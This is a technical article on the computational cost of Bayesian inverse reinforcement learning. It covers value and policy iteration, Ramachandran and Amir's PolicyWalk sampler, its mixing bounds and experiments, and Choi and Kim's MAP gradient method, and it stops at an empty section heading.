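# The computational cost of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and its limits in large environments

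## What Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches an expert, such as a taxi driver choosing roads, and assumes that the expert is pursuing some numerical reward more or less competently. The method then computes a probability distribution over the reward functions that the expert may be pursuing. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the first algorithm in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which put IRL into Bayesian form. Stuart Russell had posed the IRL problem in 1998, and control theorists had worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s.

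Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, as when a biologist models an animal or a poker program models its opponent. More often the goal is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine infers the expert's reward and then uses it to choose its own actions. Copying the expert's actions is simpler, but a reward function carries over to new circumstances. For example, knowing that a driver dislikes hills still helps to predict the route after a bridge closes, when a record of past turns may be useless.

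To judge whether a candidate reward explains what the expert did, the observer normally has to work out the best behaviour under that reward. This takes considerable computation for each candidate, and there are a great many candidates.

### Planning in a Markov decision process

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward can depend on both the state and the action, but Ramachandran and Amir let it depend only on the state because demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of individual actions. The examples below do the same.

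The central quantity is the optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from there. The value of each state depends on the values of the states it leads to, so all of them have to come out together. The maximum also makes the system nonlinear, which rules out solving it with one matrix inversion. Finding the optimal Q-values for a given reward is the planning problem, or forward problem.

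Value iteration and policy iteration are the two textbook ways to solve this equation. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the results as new guesses. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Policy iteration starts with a policy. Fixing the policy removes the maximum from the equation, so the values of $N$ states can be found by solving $N$ linear equations in $N$ unknowns. The program solves these, switches to a better action in each state that has one, and repeats until no switch helps.

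*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey first published in 1995, gives the number of arithmetic operations each method needs. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, one sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $MN^2$ operations. One round of policy iteration takes on the order of $N^3$ to solve the linear equations and another $MN^2$ to improve the policy. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is roughly 4 million operations per sweep and a billion per linear solve. Policy iteration usually needs fewer rounds, but each can require a prohibitive amount of computation, as Kaelbling (1996) pointed out in *Computational Complexity*. Sweeps take fewer operations when most transitions are impossible. On a road map, where each junction leads to only a handful of others, nearly all $N^2$ terms are zero.

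The amount of computation depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ as well as the size of the environment, because $\gamma$ affects the number of sweeps. Littman and colleagues give an upper bound for value iteration that has $1-\gamma$ in its denominator, and they constructed a three-state problem on which the number of sweeps grows faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Modeling an expert who looks far ahead therefore takes more computation than modeling a short-sighted one, even on the same map.

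### From behaviour back to reward

IRL is the inverse of the planning problem. The observer tries to infer the unknown reward from a list of demonstrations, each recording a state and the action the expert took in it. The observer also knows the possible states and actions, the discount factor and usually the transition probabilities.

For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. It also includes sensible rewards that differ only by a constant, because adding the same $c$ to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and changes no decision. Some of this ambiguity remains even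 with unlimited data, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ng and Russell added a tie-breaking rule to return the one reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, whereas Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a weight.

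The weights start from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors. A uniform prior between a minimum and a maximum reward suits an observer with no initial opinion about the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplace prior, which peaks at zero, suits the many problems in which most states have rewards near zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they proposed a Beta distribution that concentrates probability near the two ends of the reward range.

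Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the expert's actions if a given reward were the true one. The standard choice is a softmax over the optimal Q-values:

$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the expert favours actions with higher Q-values. When $\beta$ is near zero, the expert picks almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all of the probability goes to the best action. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but makes them less likely the more value they lose. An all-zero reward now predicts an expert who acts at random, so it no longer explains every set of demonstrations as well as any other reward could. Given the Q-values, the model treats the expert's choices as independent, so the likelihood of a set of demonstrations $D$ is the product of the probabilities of the individual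 choices.

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the demonstrations:

$$P(R|D) = \frac{P(D|R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

The full likelihood also includes the transition probabilities, but they are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel. The softmax depends on the reward $R$ only through $Q^*$, and computing $Q^*$ from $R$ requires solving the planning problem.

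### A two-state example

A small example environment has two states, A and B. In A the expert can stay or go to B. B is absorbing, which means the expert can't leave it. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 1. Two candidate rewards have equal prior probability. Reward 1 gives 1 per step in B and 0 in A, and reward 2 gives 1 per step in A and 0 in B.

Under reward 1, being in B has a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Going from A to B gives no reward now and leads to a value of 10 one step later, so its Q-value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. This is the best action in A, so A has a value of 9, and staying for one more step before going has a value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Under reward 2, B has a value of 0. Going from A to B gives a reward of 1 for the current step in A and nothing afterwards, so its Q-value is 1, while staying in A forever has a value of 10.

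| | Reward 1 (B pays) | Reward 2 (A pays) |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^*(A,\text{go})$ | 9 | 1 |
| $Q^*(A,\text{stay})$ | 8.1 | 10 |
| Probability of "go" | 0.711 | 0.00012 |
| Posterior after one "go" | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Posterior after one "stay" | 0.224 | 0.776 |

Suppose the observer sees the expert go once. This action has probability $e^9/(e^9 + e^{8.1}) = 0.711$ under reward 1 and $e^1/(e^1 + e^{10}) = 0.00012$ under reward 2. With equal priors, the posterior probability of reward 1 after this single action is $0.711/(0.711 + 0.00012)$, or about 0.9998.

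A single "stay" would have been weaker evidence than the "go". Under reward 1, staying for one step loses only 0.9 in value, so the model gives it a probability of 29 percent, whereas leaving A under reward 2 loses 9 and is therefore very unlikely. These conclusions also depend on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same "go" would raise the probability of reward 1 only to 0.64. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so the observer has to get the scale of one or the other from something other than the demonstrations.

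The constant shift described earlier also applies here. A reward of 1 in A and 2 in B gives Q-values of 19 and 18.1, and hence the same probability of 0.711 for "go". No number of further demonstrations could distinguish it from reward 1, so any difference between their posterior probabilities must come from the prior.

Geometric series gave the values in this example, but a program would have to iterate. Value iteration started from zero needs 66 sweeps to get within 0.01 of the true values under reward 1, or 917 if the discount factor is 0.99. Policy iteration started from "stay" needs two linear solves. With either method, the program has to repeat the computation for reward 2, because the best action in A changes and so does the value of A.

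Two hypotheses are easy to handle, but the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of states. If each state's reward can take ten levels, two states give 100 hypotheses and $N$ states give $10^N$. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran some of their tests on eight-by-eight grids, which are small by the standards of the field. With ten reward levels per cell, such a grid would have $10^{64}$ reward functions. Treating reward functions that differ by a constant as one hypothesis reduces the number from 100 to 19 for two states, but only by about 0.1% for 64 states.

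### Why anyone wants the whole distribution

One way to reduce the computation is to find only the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Work applying IRL to real roads and robots has generally used a point estimate of some kind instead of the full posterior.

A point estimate of the reward leaves out the risk of bad outcomes, as the two-state example shows. After the observer has seen one "stay", reward 2 has probability 0.776, and an apprentice now has to choose between staying in A for good and going to B at once. Staying is better under the MAP estimate, reward 2, and it also has the higher expected return over the posterior, 7.8 against 2.8 for going. But there is a 22 percent chance that reward 1 is the true one, and then staying earns nothing. Going earns at least 1 under either reward, so an apprentice who cares about bad outcomes would go. Bajgar and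 colleagues compute cautious policies by choosing the one with the best average return over the worst 10 percent of cases in the posterior. They need the posterior for this because a point estimate gives only a single reward.

The other main use of the uncertainty is deciding which demonstration to ask the expert for next. A demonstration starting in B would give no information about the reward, because the expert has only one action available there and every reward predicts it, but a second demonstration from A could be very informative. In a larger environment, the observer can look for the starting state from which a demonstration would reduce the uncertainty most, but needs to know the current uncertainty to do so.

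Ramachandran and Amir proved that an apprentice that only needs to maximize expected return can plan using the mean of the posterior over rewards and ignore the posterior's spread. The mean still depends on the whole distribution. They expected the IRL posterior to have several separate peaks, which would make its highest point a poor approximation of the mean.

### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior has no explicit formula except in a few special cases, and computing $P(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, requires a sum over every hypothesis. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this sum by drawing samples from the posterior with a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a new reward function, often close to the current one, and divides the posterior density of the proposal by that of the current reward. $P(D)$ cancels in this ratio, so the program doesn't need to compute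 it. If the ratio is at least 1, the walk moves to the proposal. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio or stays where it is for that step. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, uses this method.

Suppose such a walk moves between the two rewards of the example after one observed "go". The ratio in favour of reward 1 is about 5,760, so the walk always accepts a move from reward 2 to reward 1 but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.00017. Over a long enough run, it spends 0.9998 of its time at reward 1, which is the correct proportion. But a run of 1,000 steps that begins at reward 1 has an 84 percent chance of never leaving it. In a large space, where almost every proposal is a reward the program has not evaluated before, a rejected proposal also takes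 as much computation as an accepted one, because the program has to find the proposal's Q-values before it can reject it.

Mixing refers to how fast the influence of the starting point fades and the walk covers the whole distribution. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes how simple random walks struggle with this. Long jumps mostly land on implausible rewards and are rejected, while short jumps produce nearly identical samples. Theory guarantees convergence only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so in practice people run several walks from scattered starting points and check that they agree.

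Because successive samples resemble each other, their raw number overstates what they are worth. The usual correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would pin down an average equally well. The formula in Stan's *Posterior Analysis*, a chapter in the manual of a program for Bayesian statistics, is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{steps}}}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \rho_t},$$

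where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between samples $t$ steps apart. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation decays geometrically from there, the denominator is 199, and 10,000 steps yield about 50 effective samples. The error of an estimate falls with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

Ramachandran and Amir called finding the optimal Q-function for a new reward "an expensive operation". A walk that solves the planning problem from scratch at each step does this about 200 times per effective sample at that level of correlation. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, 66 sweeps bring every value within 0.01 of its optimum, as in the example. Each sweep takes 4 million operations, so one effective sample takes about 53 billion.

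## The first algorithm and the sources of its cost, 2007

Ramachandran and Amir designed PolicyWalk so that most steps would not require solving the planning problem from scratch. It extends GridWalk, an existing sampler that moves at random between the points of a grid, by keeping a record of the optimal policy as it moves from one reward function to the next.

With $N$ states, a reward function is a list of $N$ numbers, or a point in $N$-dimensional space. The grid consists of the points whose coordinates are all multiples of a step size $\delta$. Ramachandran and Amir cite Vempala's 2005 survey for GridWalk. *Geometric Random Walks* defines the neighbours of a point as the points that differ from it by $\delta$ in exactly one coordinate, so one move raises or lowers the reward of only one state, by $\delta$.

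### PolicyWalk step by step

The program starts from a random grid point $R$ and finds the optimal policy $\pi$ for it by policy iteration. It then repeats four steps.

1. Pick one of the neighbours of $R$ at random and call it $\tilde R$.
2. Compute the Q-values of the old policy under $\tilde R$: the total reward from taking each action once and following $\pi$ afterwards.
3. Check whether any action in any state now has a higher Q-value than the action $\pi$ prescribes there. If none does, $\pi$ is still optimal, and the Q-values from step 2 are the optimal ones. Otherwise, run policy iteration, starting from $\pi$, to find the new optimal policy and its Q-values.
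4. Accept or reject $\tilde R$ by the usual MCMC rule, using the ratio of the two posterior densities. After a rejection, stay at $R$ and keep the old policy.

The points the walk visits are the samples. Ramachandran and Amir averaged them to estimate the posterior mean, but later researchers argued for using the MAP estimate instead.

Step 2 takes little work because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward:

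$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. Once the program has the inverse matrix, raising one state's reward by $\delta$ just adds $\delta$ times one column of that matrix to the values. The program can store coefficients for the Q-values in the same way and then update each Q-value with one multiplication and one addition.

In the two-state example, the policy "go" has Q-values of $R(A) + 9R(B)$ for going and $1.9R(A) + 8.1R(B)$ for staying. Staying is better only when $R(A)$ exceeds $R(B)$, so the policy stays optimal and the same coefficients apply across half of the grid. Suppose the expert has gone once, the walk is at reward 1 (0 in A, 1 in B), and the program proposes raising the reward in A to 0.05. The Q-values become 9.05 for going and 8.195 for staying. Going is still better, so the program does no planning for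 this step. The probability of the observed "go" falls from 0.711 to 0.702, and the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.987.

Now suppose that both rewards are 0.5 and the program proposes 0.55 for A. The formulas give 5.05 for going and 5.095 for staying, so the old policy is no longer optimal. But 5.095 is the value of staying once and then going, and the expert would do better to keep staying. Policy iteration switches to staying for good and finds the correct value, 5.5, after one linear solve.

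### What the old policy saves

Ramachandran and Amir expected that the optimal policy would change only slightly, if at all, and that a few rounds of policy iteration would therefore be enough to update it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same practice.

When a step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the program can update the stored Q-values, which takes about 600 multiplications and as many additions on a 12-by-12 grid with 144 states and 4 actions. Evaluating a policy afresh by solving the linear equations takes on the order of 3 million operations, thousands of times more. After a change of policy, however, the program needs new coefficients, and computing those from scratch takes at least as much work as a linear solve.

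The average computation per step depends on how often the optimal policy changes. With two states, it changes only when the walk crosses the line $R(A) = R(B)$. With 144 states and 4 actions, a policy is optimal only while 432 inequalities hold, one for each alternative action in each state, and a move can violate any of them. A smaller $\delta$ makes policy changes rarer, but the walk then needs more moves to cover the same distance.

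The shortcut's main weakness is that it relies on successive rewards being nearly the same, which makes the samples nearly the same too. If the program proposed a distant reward function, the old policy would often be a poor starting point and policy iteration would need more rounds.

Later writers still counted planning among the main obstacles. The 2016 survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning usually scales poorly, and Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it the most important limitation of the existing samplers.

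### Three factors that multiply

For a walk that changes one reward at a time, the work per effective sample is roughly

$$\text{operations per move} \times \text{moves per reward coordinate} \times \text{number of coordinates}.$$

If rewards run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, each coordinate is 40 steps wide. A random walk keeps retracing its path, so after $k$ moves it is typically only about $\sqrt{k}$ steps from where it started, and crossing 40 steps takes about $40^2 = 1{,}600$ moves. Each move changes only one coordinate, so with 144 states, each with its own reward, the walk needs about $144 \times 1{,}600$, or 230,000, moves before every reward has had time to cross its range.

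The crossing estimate is a rough count for a flat posterior, where the walk never rejects a move inside the range. The formula for effective sample size gives about 680 moves per coordinate, or 98,000 for all 144, which is a little less than half the crossing estimate. Demonstrations can narrow the plausible range of a reward, which leaves less distance to cover, but they also cause rejections, so a real posterior could require fewer moves or more.

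Demonstrations can also make the rewards of different states correlated in the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues found in 2024 that some of these correlations were very tight for a nine-state grid. When two rewards can only rise and fall together, a sampler that changes them one at a time has to take small steps. On that grid they collected a million PolicyWalk samples, compared with 1,000 from a version that used the gradient of the posterior to propose longer moves.

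The table below adds the planning work, for 4 actions and 1,600 moves per coordinate. The third column gives the multiplications needed if the optimal policy never changes, and the last column gives the operations needed if every move requires one linear solve.

| States | Moves | Policy never changes | One linear solve per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25,600 | 1.6 million | 105 million |
| 144 | 230,400 | 133 million | 690 billion |
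| 1,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4 billion | 1.6 quadrillion |

The total computation grows with the square of the number of states in the faster case and with the fourth power in the slower one. Bajgar and colleagues measured PolicyWalk's running time at 0.86 seconds per effective sample with 9 states and 246 seconds with 144, which is roughly quadratic growth.

Halving $\delta$ multiplies the number of moves by four. At $\delta = 0.01$, crossing one coordinate takes 40,000 moves, and crossing 144 coordinates takes 5.8 million. A coarser grid requires fewer moves, but its neighbouring points may differ so much in posterior density that the walk rejects most proposed moves.

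The number of coordinates does not have to equal the number of states. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the reward as $r = \Phi w$, where each column of $\Phi$ lists the values of one known feature, such as the slope of a road, and $w$ holds the weights to infer. If $\Phi$ is the identity matrix, every state-action pair has its own reward. With ten features and the same range and step size for the weights, the walk needs about 16,000 moves regardless of the number of states. Using a small number of features therefore reduces the number of moves, but each move still requires planning in the full environment.

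In practice, people used Bayesian IRL mostly on problems with few coordinates. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) attributes the method's restriction to low-dimensional problems, often with a handful of hand-made features, to the need to solve a planning problem for each proposal. The experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) show the same division. They used PolicyWalk with gradient-guided moves where the rewards had a common structure, and a faster sampler where every state had its own random reward. They also restarted the sampler after each new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples each time, so an observer who chooses demonstrations one by one has to sample again for every choice.

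### The rapid-mixing theorem

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps if the prior is uniform and no reward exceeds some $R_{\max}$ of order $1/N$. This qualifies as rapid mixing, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial. The bound does not include the planning work in each step.

A bottleneck, like the size of the space, can make a walk mix slowly. Vempala describes a bottleneck as a division of the space into two parts between which the walk rarely steps. If the chance of leaving the smaller part is $\varphi$ per step, the walk takes about $1/\varphi$ steps to cross once, and the general bound on mixing time is proportional to $1/\varphi^2$. A density with two peaks and a deep valley between them has such a bottleneck.

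A log-concave density has no valleys: along the line between any two points, its logarithm never dips below the straight line that joins the values at the ends. IRL posteriors need not have this property. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used a theorem that David Applegate and Ravi Kannan had proved in 1991 for densities that are only nearly log-concave. *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples* (2007) calls that work an important exception in a literature that had given little attention to densities without log-concavity. In the form that Ramachandran and Amir quote, a grid walk on a cube with $n$ coordinates between $-d$ and $d$ mixes in

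$$O\!\left(n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2b} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps. Here $L$ limits how steeply the log density can change, and $b$ is the furthest that the log density can dip below the straight line between two points. For a log-concave density, $b$ is zero.

*Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion* (2024) explains that Applegate and Kannan made the grid fine enough for the function to change by at most a small constant within each cell. The number of cells across the cube is then proportional to $dL$. The factor $(dL)^2$ in the bound corresponds to the $40^2$ in the rough count above, and the bound also has one more factor of $n$ and the exponential.

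To apply this to IRL, Ramachandran and Amir took the log density to be $\beta$ times the sum of the optimal Q-values of the observed actions. Under any fixed policy, the corresponding sum is linear in the reward, so it has no dips. The optimal Q-values are at least as high as those of the fixed policy, and no Q-value can be larger than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ or smaller than $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $N$ observed actions, the log density therefore lies above a linear function by no more than

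$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, the $N$ cancels and $b$ is a constant. The width $d$ is then proportional to $1/N$ and $L$ to $N$, which leaves $N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon$.

However, the constant is so large that the bound gives no practical assurance for any $N$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $b$ is 20 and the factor $e^{2b}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

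Small rewards also make the modelled expert choose more randomly, because the likelihood depends on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Ramachandran and Amir argued that the limit on $R_{\max}$ "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. With $\beta$ fixed, however, this rescaling changes the likelihood. With 144 states and rewards no larger than 1/144, the Q-values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 0.125. An expert with $\beta = 1$ and four actions then takes the best one at most 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A single observed action can change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 1.21, whereas one "go" in the two-state example changed them by a factor of 5,760.

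Recovering the original expert requires multiplying $\beta$ by the factor by which the rewards shrank. This restores the $N$ in $b$ and makes the bound exponential in the number of states.

| Range of rewards (144 states) | $\beta$ | Highest possible probability of one action | $b$ | $e^{2b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | above 0.999 | 2,880 | about $10^{2501}$ |
| −1/144 to 1/144 | 1 | 0.274 | 20 | about $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
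| −1/144 to 1/144 | 144 | above 0.999 | 2,880 | about $10^{2501}$ |

The $N$ in the formula for $b$ relies on another assumption, that the number of observations is at most the number of states, or at least stays in proportion to it. The sum has one term for each observed action, not one for each state, so more demonstrations from the same environment weaken the guarantee.

The proof also has a gap. Ramachandran and Amir dropped the denominator of the softmax as a normalizing constant, but it depends on the reward, so dropping it changes the density. For example, reward 1 and the same reward with 1 added in both states explain a "go" equally well, with a probability of 0.711. Without the denominator, only the Q-values of going count, 9 and 19, and the shifted reward looks $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. Under that density, the most likely rewards would tend to be high everywhere,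 whatever the expert did.

This gap can be repaired because two Q-values in the same state differ by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how much the full log-likelihood of one action can vary across the cube. Summing over $N$ observations gives $b \le 4\beta\gamma N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.8 times the original when $\gamma = 0.9$. A theorem of the same form therefore holds for the true posterior, with an even larger constant. The exponential dependence on $\beta N R_{\max}$ is the more serious problem.

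The bound does not prove that PolicyWalk mixes slowly, because it is an upper limit that covers every density with a given $b$, including the worst. The formula for $b$ is also a crude estimate. In the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, it gives $b = 40$ and a factor of $e^{80}$, or about $6 \times 10^{34}$. But the posterior after one "go" is exactly log-concave. The advantage of going is $0.9(R(B) - R(A))$ when B has the higher reward and $9(R(B) - R(A))$ when A does, and the logarithm of the resulting probability has no dip, so the true $b$ is zero. After one "stay" the posterior does have a dip, but the true $b$ is only about 0.4.

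*Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound with the same kind of exponential. It studies a walk that jumps along random lines instead of stepping between grid points, and its bound on the walk's mixing time contains $e^{6b}$. This too is an upper bound, so to show that mixing is slow, someone would have to find a bottleneck in an actual IRL posterior. Chan and van der Schaar point out that the 2007 theorem does not apply to infinite state spaces, so it gives no guarantee there.

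### The experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, drawing the true reward of each state from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped it when its policy was close to optimal. The other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. The algorithm received the experts' trajectories and a uniform prior, which did not match the Gaussian used to generate the rewards.

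They compared the results with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, which returns a single reward function. They measured the distance between the estimated and true reward vectors, and the value an apprentice would lose by following the policy learned from the estimate. PolicyWalk did substantially better on both. The lost value is the more informative measure, because the distance depends on the scale of the rewards, which demonstrations alone do not determine.

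These results support the posterior mean as an estimate, but they are weak evidence that the sampler had converged. An average over a walk that has explored only part of the posterior can still outperform a method not designed for imperfect experts. By the rough count above, a walk over 1,000 states would need 1.6 million moves to cross every coordinate once. The paper gives no chain lengths, step sizes or running times for these tests, so readers cannot tell how many effective samples each average was based on.

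Ramachandran and Amir separately tested the posterior itself on a problem with 16 states. They collected randomly generated rewards that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and treated these as the true distribution. They then plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states against each other, for both this collection and PolicyWalk's samples, and the two plots looked very similar. The match also suggests that the program kept the softmax denominator that the proof left out, since otherwise the samples should have concentrated at high rewards.

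This is better evidence of correct sampling than the larger tests provide, but it covers only one small problem and two of its 16 rewards, and the comparison was made by eye. It would also be hard to repeat in a large environment, because fewer random rewards exactly reproduce a trajectory as it gets longer and visits more states. Collecting the reference distribution soon becomes harder than running the sampler.

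The last experiment compared priors on generated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. States that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir built this similarity into the prior with the Ising model, a formula from physics that links neighbouring states. The estimates were significantly closer to the true rewards than with a uniform or Gaussian prior. A prior of this kind improves the estimates but does not reduce the number of coordinates, so the walk still has to change the same number of rewards one at a time.

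In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (2012), Michini and How wrote that several inefficiencies in the original algorithm prevented its use on larger problems.

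## Computing one best reward or fewer states, 2011 to 2013

PolicyWalk needs many moves because a random walk has to visit every plausible reward in proportion to its probability. A program that only has to find the most probable reward can keep moving to more probable rewards until it reaches a maximum. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim kept the softmax likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir but replaced the sampling with gradient ascent to the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

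### The gradient of an optimal Q-value

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves all the rewards a little in the direction in which the log posterior rises fastest. The prior's contribution to that direction is easy to compute. Each observed action contributes

$$\nabla \log P(a|s,R) = \beta\Big(\nabla Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{a'} P(a'|s,R)\,\nabla Q^*(s,a')\Big),$$

so the program needs to know how each optimal Q-value responds to each reward. This looks awkward, because $Q^*$ comes out of a planning algorithm and not a formula.

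The linearity that PolicyWalk exploits solves the problem. Choi and Kim call the set of rewards under which a policy $\pi$ is optimal its reward optimality region. Inside that region, $V^*$ is linear in $R$, so its gradient is simply the matrix in PolicyWalk's value formula. If the reward depends only on the state,

$$\nabla V^* = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}, \qquad \nabla Q^*(\cdot,a) = I + \gamma T^a (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1},$$

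where $T^a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding inverse for rewards that also depend on the action.

For any reward, $V^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, one for each policy. A maximum of linear functions is convex and has kinks only where two of them cross. In the two-state example, the optimal Q-value of staying in A is $1.9R(A) + 8.1R(B)$ when B has the higher reward and $10R(A)$ when A does. The kink lies on the line $R(A) = R(B)$, which has no area. In general, the boundaries between regions have no volume, so $Q^*$ is differentiable almost everywhere. On a boundary, the program can use the gradient from either side.

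Suppose the expert in that example has chosen "go" once, and each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. At reward 1 (0 in A, 1 in B), the observed "go" pushes the reward in A down and the reward in B up, each at a rate of 0.26, while the prior pushes the reward in B down at a rate of 1. The climb ends at −0.32 in A and 0.32 in B. Going remains the best action throughout, so the whole climb needs only one matrix inverse.

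The posterior can have several peaks even though $Q^*$ is convex, because the log of the softmax subtracts one convex function from another. Gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, which may not be the MAP estimate.

### What a gradient step still costs

When a step takes the reward into a new region, the program must solve the planning problem again and invert a new matrix. The inversion alone takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, or about 190 million for a 24-by-24 grid. Choi and Kim therefore had the program store each policy it found along with the policy's region, which is defined by a list of linear inequalities. If a new reward satisfies every inequality in a stored list, the program reuses that policy's gradient. This made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

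Gradient ascent is faster than PolicyWalk mainly because it takes fewer steps. Each step changes every coordinate at once, and the program can stop when it reaches a peak, while PolicyWalk has to continue until its samples cover the distribution. On the 24-by-24 grid with 36 reward weights, PolicyWalk took much longer to converge than gradient ascent, and the gap was larger with 144 weights.

Computing only one best reward function gives the observer no measure of uncertainty, which rules out both the cautious policies and the choice of informative demonstrations described earlier. The same choice arose in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which infers a person's preferences from an observed state of the environment. In initial experiments, the researchers' sampler was slower and noisier than their gradient method, so they tested it no further, although they noted that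 a full posterior would allow risk-averse policies and targeted questions, among other things.

### Older methods as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim also showed that several earlier non-Bayesian IRL methods maximize an objective with the same form as a log posterior. They replaced the softmax likelihood with a general one proportional to $\exp(\beta f)$, where $f$ scores how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

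| Method | What $f$ measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | The expert's return minus the best possible return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, or its square as a penalty | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | The squared difference between learned and observed action probabilities, as a penalty | Uniform |
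| Maximum entropy IRL | The log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

Maximum margin planning, for example, minimizes a measure of misfit plus a penalty on the sum of squared rewards. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a narrower prior corresponds to a heavier penalty. Ramachandran and Amir had already stated a similar result in 2007, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known.

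The equivalence is only loose. A likelihood has to sum to one over all possible demonstrations, and the constant that ensures this usually depends on the reward. The proofs leave that constant out, just as the rapid-mixing proof left out the softmax denominator. Maximum entropy IRL does define a probability model of the expert's paths, but some of the other scores only have the form of a log-likelihood. The table still helps explain why Bayesian IRL needed so much more computation than the other methods, because they all searched for one best answer while PolicyWalk approximated a whole distribution.

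### The mean or the peak

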